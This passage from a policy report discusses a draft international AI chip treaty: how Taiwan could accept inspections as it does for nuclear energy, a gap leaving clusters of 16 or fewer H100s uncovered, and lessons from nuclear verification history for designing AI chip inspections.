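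Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status could prevent it from joining as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The draft also does not cover sets of 16 or fewer H100s. A's surplus would divide into 6,250 sets of 16. The draft forbids members to split up their chips to avoid the rules, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would struggle to find sets of fewer than 100.

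Nuclear inspections show the risk of relying on what states declare. According to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the early system focused on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, although all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. After Iraq came close, governments gave inspectors stronger powers to investigate undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger system. For AI chips, he recommends starting with a limited system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will.
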